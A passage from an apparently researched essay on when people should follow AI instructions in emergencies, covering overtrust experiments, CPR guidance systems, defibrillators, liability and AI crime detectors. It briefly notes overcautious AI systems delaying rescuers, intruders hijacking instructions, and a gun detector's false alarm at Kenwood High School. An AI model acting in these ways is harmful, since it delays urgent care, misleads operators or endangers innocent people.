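Robinette's robot pointed to an exit, so the people who followed it in the main experiment were not clearly wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task with right and wrong answers. Participants acted as the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible, but its feedback was random.

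When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The 423 online participants in the second experiment did so in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. It made no difference whether the robot was physically in the room or projected on a screen.

Holbrook and colleagues do not separately report how often people reversed a correct first judgement, but their totals allow a rough estimate. If first judgements were as accurate on the trials with disagreement as on all trials, people in the first experiment reversed about 53% of their correct judgements and 72% of their incorrect ones. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% and 62%, which conflicts with the paper's finding that people were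 less likely to reverse correct judgements.

The participants had some reason to give way to the robot. They never learned whether an answer had been right, so they had no way to tell that the robot's feedback was random. They also gave way mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49% in the judgements they gave up and 66% in the ones they kept. If the robot had been right 95% of the time, changing their answers would usually have helped.

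Participants were also more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Holbrook and colleagues think this suggests that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. But the task involved symbols on a screen and, according to the paper, was not particularly stressful.

The robot told people its interpretation of the image without arguing for it, but conversational systems can argue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered hard questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser by text. The first experiment included 123 students and used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, as the adviser. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, and the students saw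 the correct answer after each conversation.

When the adviser disagreed with a student in the first conversation, it persuaded the student 81% of the time if its answer was true and 61% of the time if it was false, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. The fifth conversation covered a question the student had felt unsure about. There the adviser persuaded students of 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones, so the students may no longer have been telling true answers from false ones.

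Students were especially easy to mislead when the adviser had a good record. After being right in four conversations, it persuaded all but one of 24 students to accept a false answer in the fifth. Students were more resistant to an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row, but it still persuaded 61% of them. When the researchers asked why it had been wrong, students thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely. An operator may find it just as hard to tell whether a system is mistaken or working against her.

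### The feeling of acting under orders

Someone who obeys may also feel that the act is not fully her own. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested volunteers in pairs. One volunteer could earn extra money by pressing a key that took money from the other or gave her a painful electric shock. She chose freely in some trials, while in others an experimenter stood next to her and told her which key to press.

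A tone followed each key press, and the volunteer estimated the gap between them. People usually judge this gap to be shorter when they have acted voluntarily than when something else has moved their body. Psychologists therefore use the estimate as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. The average estimate was 370 milliseconds after a free choice and 437 milliseconds after an order. Estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in a control condition with passive movement.

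In a second experiment, volunteers rated their responsibility at 87% when they chose freely and 35% when they acted under orders. Brain recordings also showed a weaker early response to the tone after an ordered key press. An operator who reacted the same way might pay less attention to the results of her actions, which she needs to watch. This is speculation, because the experiment did not test whether people noticed mistakes.

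The effect did not depend on whether an order was to harm the other person or to leave her alone, so it might also occur when someone follows orders to help. However, the orders came from a human, and Caspar and colleagues measured how people felt when they obeyed, not how readily they refused. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, again found a weaker sense of agency in people who followed orders, and also found it in those who gave them. So when a dispatcher relays an AI system's instructions, the dispatcher and the operator might both feel that someone else is responsible.

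There is less evidence about orders from machines. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studied the reverse case, in which a person instructs a computer. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a lot of help from a computer weakened people's sense of agency, even when it helped them reach their goals. But help with a task puts much less pressure on a person than an order does.

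### Ignoring a machine that is right

People also ignore correct warnings. According to the university's account of the robot experiment, research shows that people often stay in a building when the fire alarm sounds, and sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to leave by the entrance they know. Even trained pilots have sometimes flown against a correct collision warning. In Holbrook's first experiment, by the rough estimate above, participants kept about 28% of their wrong judgements when the robot correctly disagreed.

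Distrust may be greatest when the advice concerns right and wrong. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that people who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". None described following the advice blindly. Holbrook's study, which seems to have found the opposite, set a different kind of task. Its participants had to remember a symbol, which a machine might well do better. The people in the field study had to weigh lives against moral principles, and the finding is based on what they wrote about the advice.

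The same person can therefore make both errors. An operator may accept a wrong statement about what the camera shows ("he has a knife") and reject a sound judgement about what to do ("let him go"). An alarm is also easier to ignore than a voice that tells a particular person what to do next and pauses until she has done it. Grace's call-taker gave instructions this way. Robinette's robot also gave people directions, by pointing with its arms, whereas a fire alarm does not show them where to go.

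### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the machine can be wrong. Holbrook's robot gave this warning at the start, and Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. People still followed a lot of bad advice in both experiments. Neither experiment compared people who were warned with people who weren't, so the warnings may have helped a little. *PaperTrail* (2026), in a review of earlier experiments, reports that a simple disclaimer can work if it stays in view. Spoken instructions have no screen to display a disclaimer, and repeating it before every step would slow the operator down.

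A system can also state how confident it is. *PaperTrail* cites laboratory studies in which such cues reduced over-reliance or helped people catch errors. But in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, and the paper warns that such detailed cues may not help people detect errors. When the system instead marked uncertainty about relations within its answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. An operator who hears "I'm 90% sure" might also skip checking, and an intruder could make the system report 90% confidence in anything.

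*PaperTrail* reports that explanations tend to make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas sources that people can verify reduce reliance on incorrect ones. The cyclist's wound is such a source because the operator can see whether the bleeding has stopped, but she has nothing similar to check when a system tells her that a stranger is wanted for robbery.

Some designs make people think before they accept a machine's answer, for example by asking them to decide first. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which this kind of design reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals, and they suggest testing it on more serious decisions. But their own participants had chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and they still gave it up more than half the time. Deciding first is evidently not enough when people are unsure of their decision.

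Hesitating may not help much. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in GPT-4's answers and recorded 77 people working with it. People who relied on it less had read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking an answer. Those who relied on it too much kept returning to its answers and copied whole sections. Some had doubts and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the error, which suggests that asking the same system again is a weak check. These findings are correlational, so the habits may not cause over-reliance.

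Feedback is the best-supported way to help people tell good AI advice from bad. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues report, people who saw the correct answers came to accept advice from a reliable AI adviser 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they accepted it 38% and 48% of the time, so they were no better at resisting the adviser that was always wrong. But this feedback came after each of several separate problems. An operator may face only one emergency in her life, and she may learn that an instruction was wrong only when it is too late to do anything about it.

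She would need feedback while she is still working. Grace and colleagues propose telling people about missed steps or elapsed time, and prompting them to double-check where the gauze is. They did not test these ideas. *RegulAR* (2026) describes a system that recognises errors in step-by-step tasks through an augmented-reality headset. In a preliminary study, six people wore headsets connected to GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, while they made a mug cake or set up a video meeting. The study was meant to find out what users needed, not to measure how well the help worked.

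Practising with a faulty system could also teach people to repeat its errors. In a series of experiments, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. Trainers who give operators some wrong instructions as practice should therefore tell them afterwards which ones were wrong.

### Estimates of d and f

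The experiments by Holbrook and Jones give some idea of d and f when a person already disagrees with a machine.

| | Wrong advice rejected (d) | Right advice rejected (f) | d/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment (estimated) | 0.47 | 0.28 | 1.7 |
| Jones and colleagues, first conversation | 0.39 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| Jones and colleagues, fifth conversation | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.8 |

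In the invented example with 95% reliable instructions, a check was worth making only if d/f exceeded 190 for chest compressions and 1.9 for force against a suspect. None of the ratios from these studies is close to 190. If an operator rejected instructions at the rates from Jones's first conversation, her check would lower the average value of the compressions from 9.45 to 7.66 and raise the average value of force only from 0.45 to 0.46. The check would lower the value of force to 0.42 at the rates estimated from Holbrook's experiment, and to 0.31 at the rates from Jones's fifth conversation.

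These rates may overstate how often an untrained operator would catch the machine's errors, because they come from people who had already formed a different view. In Holbrook's first experiment, people kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed with them, so they corrected very few of the errors they shared with it. Someone who has never treated a wound may have no view of her own and may accept almost everything she hears, in which case both d and f would be close to zero.

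However, an operator can sometimes see or feel that an instruction is wrong, which Jones's students could not do with a physics question. She might easily refuse to start compressions on a man who is talking to her. None of these experiments measures how often people catch such obvious errors when their hands are busy and a life seems to depend on what they do. They also don't measure d and f for instructions to use force on a real person, or for a system that can see the scene and correct the operator as she works. Even research published in 2026 often uses older models, such as GPT-4 in Liu's study and GPT-4.5 in Jones's first experiment.

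Researchers could get some of the missing numbers by repeating Grace's mannequin experiment with a current model and adding a few deliberately wrong instructions. This would show how often people giving first aid accept right instructions, how often they accept wrong ones, and how often they accept right instructions but carry them out badly.

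## Following instructions in first aid

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood and the person collapses within seconds. A bystander can keep some blood moving with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pushing hard and fast on the middle of the chest, sometimes with breaths into the mouth. Untrained people have done CPR under instruction for more than 40 years. According to a timeline in the Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor*, US emergency dispatchers began giving CPR instructions in 1981, and the first automated defibrillator designed for public use dates to 1985.

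The chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without CPR, according to UA.News' *Training of bystanders and rescuers did not improve survival rates*, which relays a report by STAT News. If each minute removes a tenth of the remaining chance, a ten-second check removes less than 2% of it, and a three-minute delay removes about 27%.

Suppose a man collapses on a station platform and the nearest person is a woman wearing an earpiece and camera glasses. The AI system instructing her has to take her through several steps, and she should trust it more on some steps than on others.

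### Making the scene safe and calling for help

Before she touches him, she should look for anything that could hurt her, such as traffic, a live cable, smoke or a violent person. The system can easily miss a danger, because the camera only films where she is looking and can't detect the smell of gas. She can turn her head, listen and sniff in a few seconds. If she gets hurt, both of them could be left without help. If she sees a danger that the system hasn't mentioned, she should stay back whatever it tells her.

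If the system warns her of a danger she can't see, she should also wait, but only long enough to ask what the danger is and look for it, because an overcautious system could keep her waiting while the man dies.

She should then call the emergency number, or point at someone and tell him to call. Putting the phone on loudspeaker keeps her hands free. Older voice assistants often didn't suggest calling. In *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues (2023) asked four of them eight questions about CPR. According to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, only 28% of the replies suggested calling emergency services, and nearly half were unrelated to CPR, including some about a film called *CPR*.

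A current system is more likely to make a subtler mistake, such as saying help is on its way when no call has gone through, or giving the wrong platform. The operator can catch both by listening for a dispatcher's voice and saying where she is herself. If the system tells her not to call, she should refuse, because the call takes little time and brings in a supervisor whom an intruder in the system doesn't control.

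Murk and colleagues list language barriers, bad audio, dropped calls, fear of the police and worry about costs among the reasons people may go without a dispatcher's telephone instructions. For those people, an AI system may be the only source of help.

### Judging whether he is breathing

The operator should shake the man's shoulders, shout, and watch his chest for up to ten seconds. If he doesn't respond and isn't breathing normally, she should assume that his heart has stopped. Gasping often causes mistakes at this step. Many people gasp or snore for a while after their heart stops, and the operator or an AI system working from sound and video could mistake this for normal breathing. A thick coat can also hide the chest from the camera, but she can open it or put a hand on his ribs.

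The check of his breathing can take ten seconds, although the invented example of compressions left room for only about three, because that example assumed the instruction was already 95% likely to be right. Before anyone has looked at his breathing, the man may simply have fainted. Once she has looked, she should not stop to check again.

*ChatCPR*, an essay by the epidemiologist John Ayers in Sensible Medicine, reports that human dispatchers take about 75 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest and that compressions start nearly three minutes into the call. By the estimate above, the man has lost about a quarter of his chance of survival by then. A system that watches from the moment he falls might save much of that time, though nobody has yet shown this in real emergencies.

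### Starting compressions

Guidelines call for pushing an adult's chest down at least five centimetres, 100 to 120 times a minute, and letting it rise fully each time. A camera in the operator's glasses can show where her hands are and how fast she is pushing, but depth is harder to judge through the glasses while she leans over the patient. She can feel the chest give, and she can feel when she is tiring and should swap with someone else.

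Her own senses can also mislead her. A rib may crack under her hands, and she may want to stop for fear of hurting him. The system would be right to tell her to carry on. She should stop if he starts to move, open his eyes or breathe normally, even if the system has not noticed.

Many people hesitate to start chest compressions because they fear injuring someone whose heart is still beating. In their review *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024) found five observational studies covering 1,031 people who had received compressions from a layperson and whom ambulance crews or hospitals later judged not to have been in arrest. Fewer than 1% had injuries, another 2% had symptoms such as chest pain, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the compressions.

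White and colleagues published one of these studies, from Washington State, in 2010. As Williamson and colleagues summarise it, dispatchers had judged 1,700 adults to be unconscious and not breathing normally, but 762 of them (45%) were not in cardiac arrest. The study followed 313 people who had received chest compressions they didn't need. Two had a broken rib, one had a broken collarbone and one had another injury. Twenty-two reported pain or discomfort, and none had internal bleeding.

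These rates may be too low. White's team had outcome data for only 247 of the 313, so the share with an injury was closer to 1.6% than 1%. A cracked rib can also go unnoticed at first, and some of the people in the review may have been in arrest when the compressions began. Williamson and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain and note that CPR injures 30–45% of people in cardiac arrest. Much of the difference may be because most of the people who didn't need compressions received them for less than five minutes, but doctors may also have looked less carefully for their injuries.

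Even so, by a rough calculation, the likely benefit of CPR when it is needed far outweighs the likely harm when it is not. About 9% of people in the United States survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Laypeople give CPR to 46%, who are two to four times as likely to survive as the rest. If CPR doubled their chances, it would raise survival from about 6% to 12%. But people who get CPR may also differ in other ways, such as being found sooner, so suppose the true gain is only half that, or three percentage points. If 1.6% of needless compressions cause an injury, and each injury counts as a tenth of a death, the follow threshold is about 5%.

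The dispatchers in White's study were right about 55% of the time, far above that threshold, so it made sense to obey them. An operator who learned that an AI system was wrong about 45% of the time would probably stop trusting it, but for this instruction that would be a mistake.

### ChatCPR and the dispatchers

*An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Instructor* (2026), published in JAMA Internal Medicine, tested how well six general-purpose AI models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, Llama and Mixtral) give CPR instructions in simulated emergencies. The emergencies varied by the patient's age and by cause, such as drowning or a collapse while jogging. The researchers scored the instructions against CPR guidelines, both on core items, such as where to press and how fast, and on a fuller standard that covered everything that gives the patient the best chance, such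 as letting the chest rise fully.

The models averaged 90% on the core items and 70% on the fuller standard. *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, an announcement by UC San Diego, which led the study, reports core scores from 79% for Gemini to 97% for Grok and Claude. Scores on the fuller standard ranged from 61% for Llama to 75% for ChatGPT.

The researchers then built ChatCPR, an open-source system based on dispatchers' training materials, and revised it to correct the failures they had seen. It scored 100% on the same scenarios, which is weak evidence because they had tuned it on those failures. They also tested it on recordings of 12 real emergency calls and compared its instructions with those the dispatchers had given. ChatCPR met 100% of the core items and 99% of the fuller list, while the dispatchers met 85% and 63%.

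The dispatchers fell furthest behind on checking whether the patient was responsive, explaining how deep and fast to push, and sending someone for a defibrillator. According to Ayers, ChatCPR's only miss was asking about responsiveness and breathing in a different order from the one the guidelines recommend.

The study measured the instructions but not how frightened people acted on them. The callers on the recordings were talking to a human dispatcher, so none of them heard ChatCPR, misunderstood it or argued with it. Good instructions can still lead to bad results. In the mannequin experiment with the bleeding shoulder, most people failed even though nearly all of them had been told to press. Checklist scores also depend on completeness, so a dispatcher who skips the advice about recoil and gets the caller pushing 30 seconds sooner might score lower but save more lives.

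Twelve calls are also too few to rule out serious failures. If a system makes no dangerous mistake in 12 calls, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The researchers call for real-world trials and want the tool to support dispatchers rather than replace them.

### Whether better instructions save lives

Telephone instructions can double how often bystanders perform CPR, but laypeople are not used to receiving them, according to Fukushima, Asai and colleagues (2020) in *The effect of 10-min dispatch-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*. *Quality of dispatch‐assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers following a standard protocol* also links such instructions to better outcomes, but notes that the CPR itself is often poor. The link to better outcomes may partly reflect which cases dispatchers recognise, since an arrest that a caller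 describes clearly may also have been noticed early.

A large randomised trial has now produced less encouraging results. In RACE-CARS, researchers randomly assigned 62 North Carolina counties, home to 8 of the state's 10 million residents, to an intervention or a control group, according to CARES, a US registry of cardiac arrests. *RAndomized Cluster Evaluation of Cardiac ARrest Systems (RACE-CARS) trial*, which describes the design, lists three main measures: faster recognition and systematic CPR instructions by dispatchers, CPR training for the public, and earlier use of defibrillators. The researchers expected about 20,000 patients and hoped to raise survival with good brain function from about 9% to 12%.

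The researchers presented the results in Chicago in November 2026 and reported no improvement in survival. According to UA.News, they do not rule out that an effect may need more time to appear. In August, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) had reported a similar pattern from HeartRunner, a trial that sent volunteers to nearby cardiac arrests. More patients received bystander CPR and defibrillation, but 30-day survival did not improve significantly.

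The two trials undermine the inference from "ChatCPR gives better instructions than dispatchers" to "ChatCPR would save more lives". Better instructions can't help a patient whom nobody finds for ten minutes, for example. But neither result means that an operator should ignore an instruction to start compressions. RACE-CARS compared whole counties, not people who received instructions with people who received none, and the control counties kept their usual care. The training may also not have reached many of the people who later saw someone collapse.

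### An AI system that corrected the dispatcher

*騰訊急救AI實時校準CPR標準 助救心臟驟停者創內地首例*, a report by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, describes a patient who survived a cardiac arrest in Kashgar, in the Xinjiang region of western China. The case became public in November 2026. The caller opened a link in a text message, which started a video call with the dispatcher. An AI system made by the technology company Tencent used the video to track the position, hand shape and speed of the bystander's compressions. When they went wrong, it alerted the dispatcher, who corrected the bystander.

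This is the relayed chain, in which the AI system speaks only to the dispatcher. The bystander hears one voice, and the dispatcher can discard a prompt that doesn't fit the scene. The AI system also takes over some of the watching and counting, for which stressed dispatchers have little attention to spare. The delay from relaying a correction does little harm once compressions have started, because the bystander continues them while the dispatcher speaks. It would do more harm before the first compression, when nothing is yet keeping the patient alive.

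HK01 calls the case the first of its kind in mainland China, but its account comes from the Shenzhen city government's news service and concerns a Shenzhen company's product. One survival isn't enough to show that the prompts made the difference. The dispatcher might have noticed the same faults unaided, or might have passed on a wrong prompt without thinking about it. Still, the design addresses the weakness of the ChatCPR study, because it responds to what the bystander's hands are doing as well as to what the caller says.

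### What a defibrillator leaves to its user

An automated external defibrillator is the established example of a machine that instructs a layperson in an emergency. When the operator switches it on, a recorded voice tells her to bare the patient's chest and stick two pads to it. The device measures the heart's electrical activity through the pads. If it detects one of the chaotic or very fast rhythms that a shock can correct, it charges and tells her to press a button, which otherwise does nothing.

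The device therefore determines whether he needs a shock, because she can't see his heart rhythm by looking at his chest. She is better placed to check that nobody is touching him, which the pads can't detect, and she has to do this before pressing the button. Fully automatic models give a warning and then deliver the shock without a button press, so she has to clear people away before the countdown ends.

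The device also depends on her to check whether he is conscious, which it can't detect. Some fast rhythms that would trigger a shock can occur in a person who still has a pulse, so the instructions say to attach the device only to someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

The defibrillator doesn't deliver a shock for a normal heart rhythm, so neither a panicking user nor a malicious voice in her earpiece can easily use it to hurt someone. A conversational system has no such built-in limit and can produce any instruction, including ones its designers never imagined.

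Bystanders still make mistakes with defibrillators. They leave the device on the wall, stick the pads over clothing or in the wrong place, touch the patient during the analysis, or wait too long before resuming compressions. "No shock advised" is especially easy to misunderstand. It can mean that the heart has no electrical activity left for a shock to correct, but a bystander may think that the patient has recovered. The bystander should resume compressions immediately unless the patient is moving or breathing normally.

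An instructing system could prevent some of these errors by watching the pads go on and explaining the message. It could also contradict the defibrillator, for example by telling her to keep pushing while the device tells everyone to stand clear. She should then follow the defibrillator, because only the defibrillator is measuring the heart. She should stop pushing to fetch one only if it is very close, and otherwise send someone else and keep pushing.

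### Handing over

The system may tell her to stop as soon as an ambulance appears on camera. She should carry on until a crew member tells her to stop or takes over, because even that handover can interrupt treatment for half a minute. If the system and the crew disagree, she should follow the crew, who can examine the man and have equipment she lacks.

The crew will want to know when he collapsed, when compressions began and how many shocks he has had. People under stress are bad at estimating time, and a system that has kept a log can give these details much more accurately. A dispatcher in Kashgar told reporters that automatic records of compressions and key times had made later review much easier. But the operator should tell the crew herself about anything the camera may have missed, such as a gasp, a fall or something he said before he collapsed. A wrong detail in the log could affect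 his treatment.

### Which instructions to follow at once

It is worth immediately starting chest compressions on someone who doesn't respond or breathe normally, or pressing firmly on a heavily bleeding wound. Both can save a life within minutes, neither does much harm if unnecessary, and the operator can usually see the basic reason for each herself. Other instructions can do lasting damage or depend on facts she doesn't have.

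| Instruction | What can go wrong | What can justify it | What to find out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a tourniquet | Severe pain, damage to the limb, or more bleeding if it is too loose | Heavy bleeding from an arm or leg that firm pressure does not control | Is blood still flowing despite the pressure? |
| Move the casualty | A worse spinal injury or more bleeding | Fire, water or traffic, or a surface too soft for compressions | What is the danger, and can someone remove it instead? |
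| Give a drug | Allergy, choking, or the wrong drug or dose | The casualty's own adrenaline injector for a severe allergic reaction, or naloxone for a suspected opioid overdose | What does the label say, and can he swallow? |
| Cut into the body | Injury that nobody at the scene can repair | Almost nothing that a bystander could judge | Does a doctor or dispatcher on a separate line agree? |

The risk of following an instruction to give a drug depends on the drug. Naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids, does very little to someone who hasn't taken any, while an opioid overdose can stop a person's breathing. An instruction to spray naloxone into the nose of an unconscious man who has opioids beside him is therefore closer to an instruction to give chest compressions than to one to perform surgery. An instruction to give someone a tablet from a stranger's bag is riskier to follow,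 because the system may have misread the packet and can't see the patient's medical history.

An instruction to cut is the hardest to check. Cutting away clothing does no harm, but if the system tells an untrained person to open someone's throat because he can't breathe, she can't judge whether the diagnosis is right or where to cut. If she can't reach a doctor or a dispatcher, she should refuse. Under this rule, someone a surgeon could have saved would occasionally die. But she would be unlikely to save him with a pocket knife, and she could kill someone who was only choking and might have coughed the object out.

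### The cyclist's wound, step by step

In the cyclist example, the passer-by has looked at the traffic, and a dispatcher is listening on her phone. When the system tells her to press her folded scarf on the wound, she does so at once because she can see the blood herself.

Then she feels something hard beneath the cloth. She says there is glass in the wound, and the system tells her to leave it in place and press on either side of it. She follows this instruction at once too. It fits what she can feel and makes sense once she knows that the glass may be plugging a damaged vessel. If the system had told her to pull the glass out, she should have refused.

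A minute later, blood is still running between her fingers. The system tells her to take off her belt and tie it round the cyclist's thigh above the wound. She should question this instruction. She keeps pressing while she describes the bleeding to the dispatcher and asks whether the dispatcher agrees. Because she doesn't stop pressing, checking does the cyclist very little harm.

The dispatcher agrees that pressure is failing but asks whether anyone has a proper tourniquet. A belt is hard to tighten enough by hand, and a loose one can stop blood from leaving the leg through the veins while it keeps flowing in through the arteries, which makes the wound bleed more. A bus driver brings a first-aid kit with a tourniquet. The passer-by follows the dispatcher's directions, fastening the tourniquet a few centimetres above the wound and tightening it until the bleeding stops.

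The cyclist screams. She wants to loosen the tourniquet, but the system tells her to leave it alone and notes the time. The system is right, because a tourniquet that works usually hurts a great deal.

A car then drives past, and the system tells her to drag him to the pavement. She can see that the bus is parked across the lane and shielding them, which the camera has not shown. She says so and leaves him where he is. If there were no bus and cars kept coming, she should move him despite the risk to his spine.

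Finally, he asks for something for the pain, and the system suggests aspirin from his bag. She refuses, and the dispatcher agrees, because aspirin makes blood clot less easily. Waiting for the ambulance crew to treat his pain will be unpleasant but is unlikely to injure him.

Without the dispatcher, the tourniquet would have been the difficult decision. If he kept bleeding heavily despite her full weight on the wound, and she had a proper tourniquet, following the system would have been better than letting him bleed. She should still have refused the aspirin.

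### Good Samaritan laws

An operator may also worry that the person she helps will sue her. In the United States, state Good Samaritan laws reduce that risk. They vary, but generally protect someone who helps in an emergency, in good faith and without payment, unless she is grossly negligent or harms the person on purpose. Gross negligence means carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake. Many states also specifically protect people who use a public defibrillator.

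Nobody has settled how far this protection extends to acts directed by AI. Michael Hogarth, who co-wrote the ChatCPR study, told UC San Diego that bystanders have strong protection against civil and criminal cases when they perform CPR, but that extending it to AI-enabled CPR "is a challenge that needs to be addressed".

The operator's own legal position looks fairly strong when the instruction is ordinary. Liability under laws of this kind usually depends on what she did, why she did it and whether anyone paid her, not on where she learned how to do it. Someone who starts compressions because a voice told her to is still a volunteer acting in good faith, and she has done what a dispatcher would have wanted. If her CPR breaks the ribs of a man who had only fainted, the AI system's mistake is unlikely to make her reasonable response grossly negligent.

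A rescuer who follows an unusual instruction could face greater legal risk. If she cuts into someone's neck because an AI system told her to, she can truthfully say that she meant well, but a court could still find that no sensible person would have obeyed. Her position would be worse if a dispatcher had told her not to do it. A recording of the instructions might support her account of what she heard, but it might also show that she ignored a warning.

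Payment is another difficulty. HK01 reports that Tencent's emergency platform is connecting with workers at the delivery companies SF Express and Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, starting in Shenzhen. Under a typical American law, a driver whose employer sent him to help someone who had collapsed might not count as an unpaid volunteer, even if he knew no more about first aid than a passerby.

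The companies that build or deploy such systems are not bystanders, and they may profit from the product. Ayers considers it an open question whether Good Samaritan protection covers them. If it does not, they have a reason to make their systems cautious, and a cautious system may tell the operator to wait for the ambulance when she should already be pushing on the man's chest.

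## Following instructions to intervene in a crime

Before an AI system can tell a passer-by to stop a thief, it has to identify a particular person as the thief, and any mistake harms that person. The suspect hasn't agreed to be stopped, and if he is innocent he gains nothing from it. By contrast, a passer-by can press on an injured cyclist's wound without deciding who caused it, and the cyclist almost certainly wants the help.

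He may also run, argue or hit her, because he sees a stranger coming at him and can't hear the voice in her ear. If he thinks she is attacking him, he may lawfully defend himself, and people nearby may take his side.

For these reasons, the follow threshold was as high as 0.91 in the invented example of using force against a suspect. A system that watches for crimes will seldom reach that threshold, because crimes are rare.

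### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector monitors street scenes, and one scene in 100,000 is an attack. The detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless scenes. Out of 10 million scenes, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms in the other 9,999,900 scenes. So 99 of its roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, are for real attacks.

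Catching every attack would hardly change this figure, but cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 9%. Where the detector is used matters even more. If one scene in 100 is an attack, as might be true outside a bar where people have already started shouting, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that scanners made by Evolv check 14,000 pupil entries each morning at 27 Baltimore high schools, and about 30% of the entries trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all of them for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. Schools can tolerate this many false alarms if staff respond to each one only by looking inside a bag, but not if they respond by tackling the pupil.

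### What the operator's own view adds

An operator at the scene can look for herself. After the alarm, the odds of a real attack are about 1 to 101. To update them with what she sees, she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it in a real attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a false alarm.

Suppose she sees a man with his arm raised over someone on the ground. If she would see this in 80% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms, the ratio is eight, and the chance of an attack rises only to 7%. Many false alarms come from scenes that look like attacks, such as friends play-fighting, so she learns little from glimpsing whatever set off the detector. If she instead sees him punch someone who is screaming for help, the ratio might be 900, and the chance rises to about 90%. If she clearly sees two people hugging, she can ignore the alarm.

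This calculation assumes that the alarm has not influenced what she thinks she sees, but an experiment by the former police officer Paul Taylor suggests that it would. In the experiment, described in Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, about 300 serving officers stood in a firearms simulator and heard a radio call about a possible trespasser. Some then heard that he appeared to be holding a gun, others that he appeared to be talking on a phone, and a control group heard nothing more. On the screen, a man pulled his hand from his pocket and pointed either a phone or a gun at them.

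When he had a phone, 62% of the officers who expected a gun shot him, compared with 28% of those who had heard nothing more and 6% of those who expected a phone. Every officer shot when he had a gun.

If each decision to shoot is treated as a report of seeing a gun, officers who had heard nothing more were 3.6 times as likely to report a gun when it was real as when it was not. Among officers who had heard "gun", the ratio was only 1.6. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being right, and an operator is no better than the officers who had heard "gun". If she looks and agrees with the alarm, that chance rises to 1.6%. She may do better with more time than the simulator allowed. Still, a system meant to get her independent opinion should probably ask her what is in the man's hand before telling her.

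### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a bag of Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while they waited for a lift home after football practice. Software from Omnilert, which scans the school's cameras for guns, misidentified the bag as a gun. Police officers soon arrived with their guns drawn, handcuffed the boys and found no weapon.

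Several people had looked at the image by then. In *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, Omnilert told CBS News that its staff received an image that closely resembled a gun, verified it and forwarded it to the school system. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, the school system's head of safety, a safety manager and an official working with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who phoned the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

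The reviewers corrected the mistake within two minutes, 17 minutes before the police arrived. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had not seen the correction. The students' lawsuit claims that she overrode it, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. It also claims that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

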